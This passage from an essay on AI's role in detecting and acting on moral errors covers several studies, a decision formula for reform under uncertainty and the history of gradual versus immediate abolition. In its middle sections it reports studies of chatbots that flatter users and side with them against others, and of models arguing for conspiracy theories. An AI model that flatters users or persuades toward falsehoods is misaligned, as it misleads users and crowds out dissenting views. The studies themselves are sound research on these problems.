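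This weakness seems fixable, since the software that found the unusual opinions could also list them for officials to read. Most would be odd or trivial (one person used AI to help brew kombucha). But officials could read 100 such comments in an hour or two, and a summary of all 1,000 comments would probably omit them.

*Habermolt* (2026) proposes going further and having an AI representative deliberate for each person, because people have to keep reading and replying to influence a long discussion. This would help someone with two jobs and no free evenings. But a person with an unusual opinion would then depend on how well a model understood it, and the summaries were weakest on unusual opinions.

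### Whether AI makes people think alike

AI could also reduce the number of dissenters. Language models learn mostly from majority views, and people then learn from the models. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) built a mathematical model of this feedback loop in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*.

Imagine 100 people trying to estimate the same thing, such as how much harm a practice does. In each round, they all get a little evidence of their own and tell an AI what they now believe. The AI combines their beliefs and reports the result. People treat its answer as independent evidence, although it is partly based on what they told it, so they count their own evidence twice and become too confident. They then report these overconfident beliefs to the AI, which counts the same evidence again.

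Whether the loop gets out of control depends on how much weight the AI gives each person's belief and each person gives the AI's. Each trip around the loop multiplies the old confidence by the number of people times the two weights. With 100 people and both weights at 0.05, the multiplier is 100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25, so repeated evidence soon fades and new evidence corrects mistakes. With both weights at 0.2, confidence quadruples on every trip even if nobody has learned anything, and the early errors outweigh all later evidence. The threshold is a multiplier of 1, which 100 people reach when both weights are 0.1.

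Above that point, a person who finds good evidence of harm will still end up trusting the shared answer more, which would make moral errors much harder to detect. However, the mathematics shows only that the group will not settle on exactly the right answer, so the group might still come close. The model also leaves out fact-checking, conversations between people, and anything the AI learns from other sources.

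Qiu and colleagues then had a small language model play 100 people who consulted an AI authority about four political questions from Reddit. The simulated people's views converged near one extreme on all four. But the same model played everyone, and nobody received new evidence, so this was an easy test of the theory.

Their real-world evidence comes from about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with two families of ChatGPT models over a year. The researchers measured the variety of ideas in what users wrote. On morality, politics and religion, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5. The trend also turned downward at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version, as the theory predicts if the new version had learned from users. But when the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, only two of the six measures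 fell by a statistically significant amount, though all six fell.

Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence. It is also weak because it only shows which topics people raise with a chatbot, and those may change because people start using it for different tasks. Someone who stops asking ChatGPT about religion may still be thinking about it.

### Flattery

A chatbot that tells users what they want to hear could keep them from taking dissenters seriously. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Other users had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time.

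The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with an AI. Those who talked to a flattering version were afterwards more convinced that they were right, and less willing to apologise or make amends, than those who talked to a more critical one. The flattering version mentioned the other person less often, but users trusted it more and were more eager to use it again. An employer who asked such an AI about a worker's complaint might never hear the worker's side.

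Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found a more hopeful result. They gave 1,500 people a series of choices, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, and asked which way they were leaning. Some then talked to an AI. The AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning, but users with opposite leanings still ended up closer together than those who had no AI. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the outcome, 82 per cent expected people with opposite leanings to move further apart.

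The two studies are compatible. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering AI with a critical one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering AI with no AI, and even a biased adviser can mention something the user had not thought of. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their AI more flattering, it brought people together less, and users liked it slightly less. But few of their participants had anything to feel guilty about. A person who profits from a practice that others call cruel is in a position more like the one Cheng and colleagues studied.

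AI also flatters dissenters, so someone with a bad theory about vaccines may get the same encouragement as someone with good evidence of abuse in a care home.

### Cranks and bad causes

Any tool that helps dissenters will also help those who are wrong, including people who campaign for worse norms. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI argues better for truth than for falsehood. Nearly 4,000 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued for or against it. With an ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points out of 100 when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against. The two effects did not differ significantly in size, although nine in ten of the theories were false.

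Other evidence also suggests that truth gives a persuader little natural advantage. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran experiments with 76,977 people and found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), truth helped only when listeners were already confident of their view, and it helped AI persuaders less than human ones. Truth may therefore do little to help dissenters, because few people are confident about a complaint they have never heard before.

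Someone has to decide how much AI helps each cause, and at present AI companies mostly do. Costello and colleagues asked four leading models to argue for conspiracy theories. Three did so in at least 88 per cent of conversations, while GPT-5.2 did so in 21 per cent and usually argued against the theory. A company that can train a model to refuse conspiracy theorists can also train it to refuse people who criticise the company or a government the company wants to please.

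The best answer is to let every dissenter use the same tools under the same rule of accuracy, so that nobody has to choose the deserving causes in advance. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points when arguing for them and lowered it by 11.0 points when arguing against them. The rule removed most of the AI's ability to promote the theories but almost none of its ability to debunk them. A second conversation that pointed out the false claims also left people whom the AI had misled believing the theory less than they had at the start.

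But an AI can mislead people with carefully chosen facts, as GPT-4o sometimes did under the accuracy rule. An accuracy rule also depends on what experts currently believe. In 1980, an AI checking a nurse's claim that newborns feel pain might have marked it false. The rule should therefore treat claims that nobody has properly tested, like the nurse's, differently from claims that good evidence contradicts, like the claim that the Earth is flat.

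Fact-checking can't settle a dispute about values. It would have forced campaigners for compulsory sterilisation in the 1920s to defend their claims about heredity, but it could not have settled whether the state may sterilise anyone. In such disputes, the people a proposal would harm need the same help as the people proposing it, and they need it before the decision is made. An AI could look for them and ask for their side, which reformers in the 1920s seldom did.

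AI can help dissenters state their case, but if it helps everyone, the dissenters who deserve attention may find it harder to get anyone to read what they write. A handwritten petition with 8,000 names once showed that many people had gone to some trouble. If anyone can produce a polished complaint in a minute, officials will receive far more of them, learn less from each, and rely more on AI summaries, which tend to leave out unusual views.

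## Weighing the cost of delay against the cost of premature reform

When officials receive a complaint about a norm from a dissenter or an AI system, they rarely know for certain whether it is right. They can change the norm now and risk a premature reform, or wait for better evidence and risk leaving the norm's victims to suffer longer. How sure they need to be before they act depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

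### How sure to be before acting

Suppose there is a chance p that a norm is a moral error. If it is one, it does h units of harm a year, and acting now ends that harm D years sooner than waiting would. If the norm is sound, the reform does c units of harm a year until people reverse it, R years later. On average, acting now prevents p·h·D units of harm and causes (1 − p)·c·R. It is the better choice when

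p·h·D > (1 − p)·c·R

Multiplying out the right-hand side and collecting the terms in p gives the threshold, which is the lowest chance of error that justifies acting now:

p > cR / (hD + cR)

Suppose a norm would do 10 units of harm a year if it were an error, a mistaken reform would do 2, and waiting for certainty would take 50 years. The threshold is 40/540, or about 7 per cent, if people could reverse the reform in 20 years, and 1,000/1,500, or about 67 per cent, if reversing it would take 500 years. The table gives other cases with the same yearly harms.

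| Years of delay avoided (D) | Years to reverse a mistake (R) | Chance of error needed to act now |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 7% |
| 50 | 50 | 17% |
| 50 | 500 | 67% |
| 5 | 20 | 44% |
| 5 | 500 | 95% |

In the first and third rows, two people could agree on how likely the norm is to be wrong and how much harm it does, but still disagree about what to do because only one of them thinks the reform would be easy to undo. Much of the disagreement between reformers and traditionalists may be about R.

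Before people reverse a harmful reform, they have to notice the harm and agree that the reform is causing it. AI could shorten both steps by monitoring the effects of a new norm from the start. It could do much less about changes in what people want, and such changes may be why China's birth rate did not recover when the one-child policy ended.

Value lock-in could prolong either a missed error or a premature reform. If AI systems enforced whichever norm a society chose, so that the society could never undo its choice, D and R would be equal and the threshold would be c/(h + c), or 17 per cent in this example. A permanent missed error would then be as much of a worry as a permanent premature reform.

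The formula treats the yearly harm as constant, but the number of people enslaved in the United States grew by about 2.5 per cent a year between 1790 and 1860. If h starts at 10 and grows at that rate, 50 years of delay causes about 975 units of harm instead of 500, and the 67 per cent threshold falls to about 51 per cent.

These units are invented, and nobody can measure the harm of most norms this precisely. The formula also assumes that waiting would eventually settle the question and that people would then act on the answer. Both assumptions favor the case for waiting.

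### What a second check adds

Suppose that 5 of a society's 100 norms are errors, and that an AI system catches 80 per cent of the errors but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the sound norms. On average, it raises 4 correct flags and 9.5 false ones, so about 30 per cent of its flags are right. In the example above, that is enough to justify a reform that people could reverse in 20 years, but far too little to justify one that would take 500 years to reverse.

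Now suppose a second system, equally accurate, checks only the flagged norms and makes its mistakes independently of the first. It confirms 3.2 of the 4 correct flags and 0.95 of the 9.5 false ones. About 77 per cent of the flags it confirms are correct, which is enough even for the reform that would take 500 years to reverse. But the two checks together find 3.2 of the 5 errors, while the first alone found 4.

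The improvement depends on the checks being independent. If the second system were a copy of the first and repeated all its mistakes, the share of correct flags would stay at 30 per cent. Two different models trained on much the same text might do only a little better. Another kind of evidence would help more, such as interviews with people who live under the norm or a comparison with places that have dropped it.

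### How long to wait for better evidence

Engineers have studied a similar problem since the 1920s, when factories wanted to detect machine faults as early as possible. A machine's readings vary even when it is working, so an alarm that responds to the first odd reading will often be false. *On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2007) observes that wanting to detect a change quickly makes people "trigger-happy", while trying too hard to avoid false alarms leads to long delays.

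In the 1960s the mathematician Albert Shiryaev found the best rule for a simple version of the problem, known as quickest detection. After each reading, the observer updates the probability that the machine has gone wrong, and raises the alarm as soon as that probability reaches a fixed threshold. No other rule with the same chance of a false alarm has a shorter average delay. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) simulated the rule with different thresholds in *Quickest Change Detection*.

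| Chance of a false alarm | Average delay, in readings |
|---|---|
| 12% | 6.9 |
| 5.9% | 8.9 |
| 0.56% | 13.9 |
| 0.056% | 18.6 |

Doubling the delay from about 7 readings to 14 makes false alarms more than twenty times rarer. After that, each further tenfold reduction takes about the same number of extra readings. When readings come quickly, a short wait can therefore prevent most false alarms. Seven more readings from a pump might take a minute. If each reading took a year, the wait would be seven years, and seven more years of the British slave trade would have meant well over 200,000 more captives.

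The delay also depends on how informative each reading is. In the textbook case, where a fault shifts the average of noisy readings, a shift half as large takes about four times as long to detect. AI could shorten the delay by making the evidence clearer, for example by combining records that people now read separately or finding a measure that responds sooner to the harm.

Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, review two extensions that matter for norms. The first covers monitoring many streams of data, which has to allow for the number of tests because even a small chance of a false alarm in each stream adds up. A system that watched 1,000 sound norms, with a 1 per cent chance of wrongly flagging each, would raise about ten false alarms. The second covers delays whose harm compounds, as it did in the United States before the Civil War. The best rule then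 adds a small fixed amount to the evidence for a fault at every step, so the alarm tends to come sooner.

The theory assumes that something was working and then went wrong. That could describe a norm about caring for elderly parents once families have become small, but it doesn't describe slavery, which was harmful from the start. The theory also assumes that the observer knows roughly what readings a good machine and a bad one give, but people arguing about a norm often disagree about what the signs of a good or bad norm are.

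### What drug regulators accept

Drug regulators face the same choice with much better data. If they approve a useless drug, patients suffer its side effects for nothing, and if they reject or delay a good one, patients suffer from the disease. The usual standard in the United States gives an ineffective drug a 2.5 per cent chance of approval. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated what chance the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should allow to minimise total harm.

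They estimated the severity of each disease from deaths and disability, on a scale from 0 to 1. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05, compared with 0.07 for the side effects of medical treatment. Because a good drug for pancreatic cancer could prevent far more harm than a useless one would do, the best standard for that disease allowed a 27.9 per cent chance of approving a useless drug. For prostate cancer it allowed only 1.2 per cent. The usual standard was therefore too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer.

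Montazerhodjat and Lo also counted the harm that patients suffer during a trial. Each extra patient makes the result more reliable but delays a good drug for everyone with the disease. The best trial for pancreatic cancer therefore had about 1,030 patients in each group, compared with about 2,410 for prostate cancer.

These figures are based on the assumption that half the drugs in such trials work. If so, about 22 per cent of the pancreatic cancer drugs approved under the looser standard would be useless. If far fewer of the drugs worked, the best standard would be stricter, just as a warning that a norm is mistaken deserves less trust when few norms are mistaken.

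The FDA can accept a greater risk that a drug will fail when patients have few other treatments, according to UCLA Anderson Review. But *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a blog post about the agency's recent advice, notes that the first approach the agency proposes is still to fix the rate of false approvals.

Fear of blame may help explain this caution. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an opinion piece from a free-market group, argues that newspapers can name the victims of a bad drug, while people who die waiting for a good one lie in an "invisible graveyard". Officials considering a moral reform may have a similar bias, because they are easier to blame for a reform that goes wrong than for a norm they inherited.

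The comparison has limits. Thousands of patients can test a drug before everyone else takes it, and the FDA can withdraw it. A dying patient who would benefit from a looser standard also takes the risk. With slavery, those who would benefit from reform and those who warned of its risks were different people.

### Pennsylvania's gradual law

In 1780 Pennsylvania became the first American state to pass an abolition law, but the law freed few people at once. According to the Pennsylvania Historical and Museum Commission's *An Act for the Gradual Abolition of Slavery*, people already enslaved remained so if their owners registered them. Children born to enslaved mothers after 1 March 1780 were not legally slaves, but they had to serve their mothers' owners until they were 28, so the law could not release any of them before 1808.

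Pennsylvania still had 3,737 slaves in 1790, 1,706 in 1800, 795 in 1810, 64 in 1840 and none by 1850. If the number fell steadily between those dates, people spent a combined 50,000 years or so in slavery there after 1790, not counting the years that the children served. Much of the early decline happened because owners freed their slaves voluntarily, an abolition society bought people's freedom, and slaves escaped.

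The assembly already believed slavery was wrong when it delayed full abolition. The law's preamble says slavery had cast people into "the deepest Afflictions" by separating and selling husbands and wives. In the formula's terms, the assembly had already put p close to 1, so only the costs of the transition could justify the delay. Those costs fell on the owners, and the law compensated them with up to 28 years of each child's work.

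The best defence of the gradual law is that an immediate one might not have passed. The gradual law passed by 34 votes to 21, and would have failed if seven supporters had changed sides. In 1781 opponents tried to repeal it and to re-enslave people whom courts had freed because their owners missed the registration deadline. Milestone Documents' *Pennsylvania* credits petitions and protests by black people with helping to defeat the attempt. It calls the 28-year term "far too long" but otherwise judges the law mostly successful.

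That defence is about winning votes, and it doesn't show that people needed 28 years to prepare for freedom. It would also have supported a shorter term if the assembly would have accepted one. Nobody can now tell whether 34 members would have voted for a 21-year term, or how many would have voted for a ten-year one.

### Heyrick's case for immediate emancipation

In 1824, British abolitionists were asking for gradual emancipation because they thought they were more likely to get it. Elizabeth Heyrick, a Quaker from Leicester, published *Immediate, Not Gradual Abolition* that year and called gradualism the "wily artifice" of the slaveholder. She thought that slaveholders knew the public's anger would fade, and that people who agreed to tolerate slavery for another year would come to tolerate it indefinitely.

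If she was right, the formula understates the harm of waiting. It assumes that a society that waits will act D years later, but a campaign that loses its supporters in the meantime may never get another chance. In 1792 the Commons voted to abolish the slave trade gradually, and the trade continued for another fifteen years, which fits her account.

Heyrick also denied that asking for less had won any goodwill from planters. They were as angry about gradual emancipation as about immediate, and said either would ruin them. They had predicted rebellion and bloodshed in response to almost every proposal to restrain them. About forty years earlier, they had raised the same alarm about a plan to let more air into the holds of slave ships.

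A forecaster who has predicted disaster ten times and been wrong each time deserves less attention the eleventh time, even if sincere. Heyrick accepted that slaveholders might really believe their warnings. An AI system could collect old predictions about the effects of reform, compare them with what happened, and report which kinds of warning had usually come true. It would have to do the same with reformers' predictions, including their prediction that slavery would fade away after 1807.

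Heyrick relied on Thomas Clarkson's survey of more than 500,000 freed people, many of whom had gained their freedom suddenly, and said he had found no case of bad behaviour or refusal to work. Her account was too favourable. In 1804, Haiti's new ruler ordered the killing of most of the remaining French colonists. But this followed a war over France's attempt to restore slavery, so it is poor evidence that people would turn violent if Parliament freed them and kept its word.

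Gradualists often compared the slave to a starving man, who would die if he ate a banquet too soon. Heyrick asked whether anyone would rescue a person gradually from the jaws of a shark. The two comparisons rest on different factual assumptions. A starving man's body can't cope with a large meal, and the gradualists needed to show that freedom would harm slaves in a similar way. Heyrick thought that slavery had caused whatever made people unready for freedom, in which case more slavery could hardly prepare them for it.

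### Apprenticeship, 1834 to 1838

The British government tried a middle course. Under the *Slavery Abolition Act, 1833* (Irish Statute Book), slaves aged six or over became "apprentices" on 1 August 1834. Field workers could be required to work for their former owners for up to 45 hours a week until August 1840, and the others had to serve until August 1838. *A Mighty Experiment* (Griffith-Hughes, 2003) gives the stated purpose as to "socialize" former slaves and turn them into wage workers, under the supervision of paid magistrates. Country Studies gives a plainer purpose, which was to stop large numbers of workers from leaving the estates.

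The apprentices did not agree that they needed the time. On the first day of apprenticeship, a crowd of mostly elderly people in Trinidad drowned out the governor by chanting "Pas de six ans" ("Not six years"), according to a course text from Achieving the Dream. In 1836 the government set up an inquiry into abuses. King's Collections' *The apprenticeship system* reports that the inquiry heard from apprentices such as James Williams and concluded that one Jamaican house of correction had used its treadmill as "an instrument of torture". The Quaker Joseph Sturge and other campaigners used the findings to turn the public against the system.

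In April 1838 Parliament passed another act, stating that "further Provisions are necessary" to protect the apprentices. The system was already collapsing, partly because a court had ruled that craftsmen on the estates did not count as apprentices. The colonies released everyone that August, two years early for the field workers. A field worker who worked the maximum legal hours had by then done about 9,400 hours of unpaid labor.

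Antigua's legislature skipped apprenticeship and freed all slaves in August 1834. The uprising planters had feared did not happen. Antigua had little spare land, so most freed people had to keep working for the estates, and the result might have been different in Jamaica. But Antigua's experience counts against the claim that slaves everywhere needed years of preparation.

The law that ended apprenticeship in Barbados suggests how a government could have managed the transition directly. According to Slavery and Freedom Laws' *An Act for terminating the Apprenticeship of the Praedial Labourers*, it freed the field workers on 1 August 1838, generally barred estates from evicting them before November, and required estates to supply the infirm with food, clothing and medicine. These measures reduced the risk that freedom would leave people homeless or hungry, without requiring anyone to work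 unpaid.

Apprenticeship benefited planters much more than apprentices. Newsday's *A false promise of equality* (2021) says that planters accepted emancipation in phases because it guaranteed them labour for longer. The people who judged the slaves unready for freedom also gained from their work, which was a reason to distrust that judgement, although "too soon" can be an honest view. They never said how anyone could tell when a slave was ready. Someone who sincerely wants to wait for evidence should be able to say what evidence would be enough and when it is likely to arrive. An AI system could ask for both, and could point out when someone had missed the date and set a new one.

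### Objections to adding up the costs

Heyrick would have rejected the formula. She argued that freedom was the slave's right, and that the planter's interest was a separate question that should not "weigh a feather in the scale". On this view, the planters' losses should not be included in c, just as a thief's loss should not count against returning stolen money.

A society could accept the objection and still use the formula by leaving out any loss that consists only in no longer profiting from the wrong. If such losses made up three-quarters of c, c would fall from 2 to 0.5, and the threshold would fall from 67 to 33 per cent. Harm to others, including the freed people, would still count. Williams similarly thinks that slaveholders in the American South were right that abolition would damage their economy, but wrong to suppose that this could outweigh ending slavery.

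Someone who refuses to trade rights against money still has to decide how sure to be before changing a law when it's unclear who has rights or when both sides may have them. Williams points out, for example, that abortion laws could be wrong in either direction.

The formula also adds up harm regardless of who suffers it, so sparing many people a small inconvenience can outweigh the suffering of a few, even if those few have already suffered for years. Heyrick thought that relief should go first to those who had suffered most, and found it perverse to keep living slaves in bondage while promising freedom to their children. One way to account for this is to give extra weight to harm to people who are already badly off. If that harm counts double, h rises to 20 and the threshold falls from 67 to 50 per cent.

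However, comparing the total harm from delay with the total harm from premature reform doesn't show who pays for the reform, or who should. Planters wanted £64 million in compensation, and Heyrick replied that if justice required compensation, the slaves should receive it first for their years of unpaid work. Parliament later compensated only the owners, partly with the apprentices' labour, so the victims of the delay helped to pay for ending it.

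A traditionalist could also object that the people who suffer from a premature reform are often poor and powerless themselves, and that it may harm them in ways reformers don't notice. This is a good reason to look for those people before acting and to include their losses in c at full weight.

### Trials, local reform and laws that expire

If a five-year trial would settle whether a norm was an error, reforming at once would avoid only five years of delay. With the same yearly harms and a reform that people could reverse in 20 years, skipping the trial would be better only if the chance that the norm was an error exceeded 44 per cent. The AI system whose flags were right 30 per cent of the time would therefore justify a trial, but its flag would justify immediate reform if the only alternative was to wait 50 years. Once a second independent check raised the chance to 77 per cent, immediate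 reform would be better than a trial.

Trials work best when the harm appears quickly and people can return to the old norm, as in the fentanyl study of newborn babies. Even that trial left eight babies without a painkiller that turned out to help. A trial of a change in family life would take much longer, and a trial of abolition would be monstrous because it would keep some people in slavery for comparison. People can also stall by running one trial after another, and ten five-year trials in a row would take as long as the 50-year wait.

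A local reform can spread to other places. According to Mount Vernon's *Gradual Abolition Act of 1780*, New York used Pennsylvania's law as a model in 1799, and in 1804 New Jersey became the last northern state to pass a gradual abolition law. Pennsylvania's example took 24 years to spread across the North, and it did not persuade the South, where slavery grew. People can also evade a local reform through neighboring places that have not adopted it. Some Pennsylvanians near the border went on illegally buying slaves from Delaware and Maryland until Pennsylvania tightened its law in 1788.

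Anthis and Anthis are more hopeful about partial reforms than Heyrick was. They conclude from the British campaign that smaller reforms are more likely to build momentum than complacency, at least if campaigners present them as steps towards ending the whole practice and don't exaggerate how much the reforms help the victims. The 1806 ban on supplying foreign buyers supports their view, since full abolition of the British slave trade followed within a year. The 1792 vote for gradual abolition supports Heyrick. Unlike that vote, which only promised to end the trade later, the 1806 law stopped part of it at once.

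A law with a sunset clause expires on a set date unless a legislature renews it. Williams prefers such laws and contrasts them with the American prohibition of alcohol, which Congress and the states wrote into the Constitution, so a majority who had seen it fail could not repeal it by an ordinary vote. A sunset clause limits R in the formula. If a mistaken reform would lapse after ten years and do no harm afterwards, the threshold falls to about 4 per cent.

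But sound reforms would lapse too. If Pennsylvania's law had expired after a year, the opponents who tried to repeal it in 1781 could have won just by blocking its renewal, and children it had protected might have become slaves for life. Also, a sunset clause ends only the law. Habits, prices and family plans formed around a reform may last much longer, so R could still be far more than ten years.

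Legislators can avoid the first problem by attaching the sunset clause to the delay instead of to the reform. The act of 1833 did this by setting an end date for apprenticeship. No one had to persuade the planters that their workers were ready, and the field workers would have been free in August 1840 even if Parliament had done nothing more.
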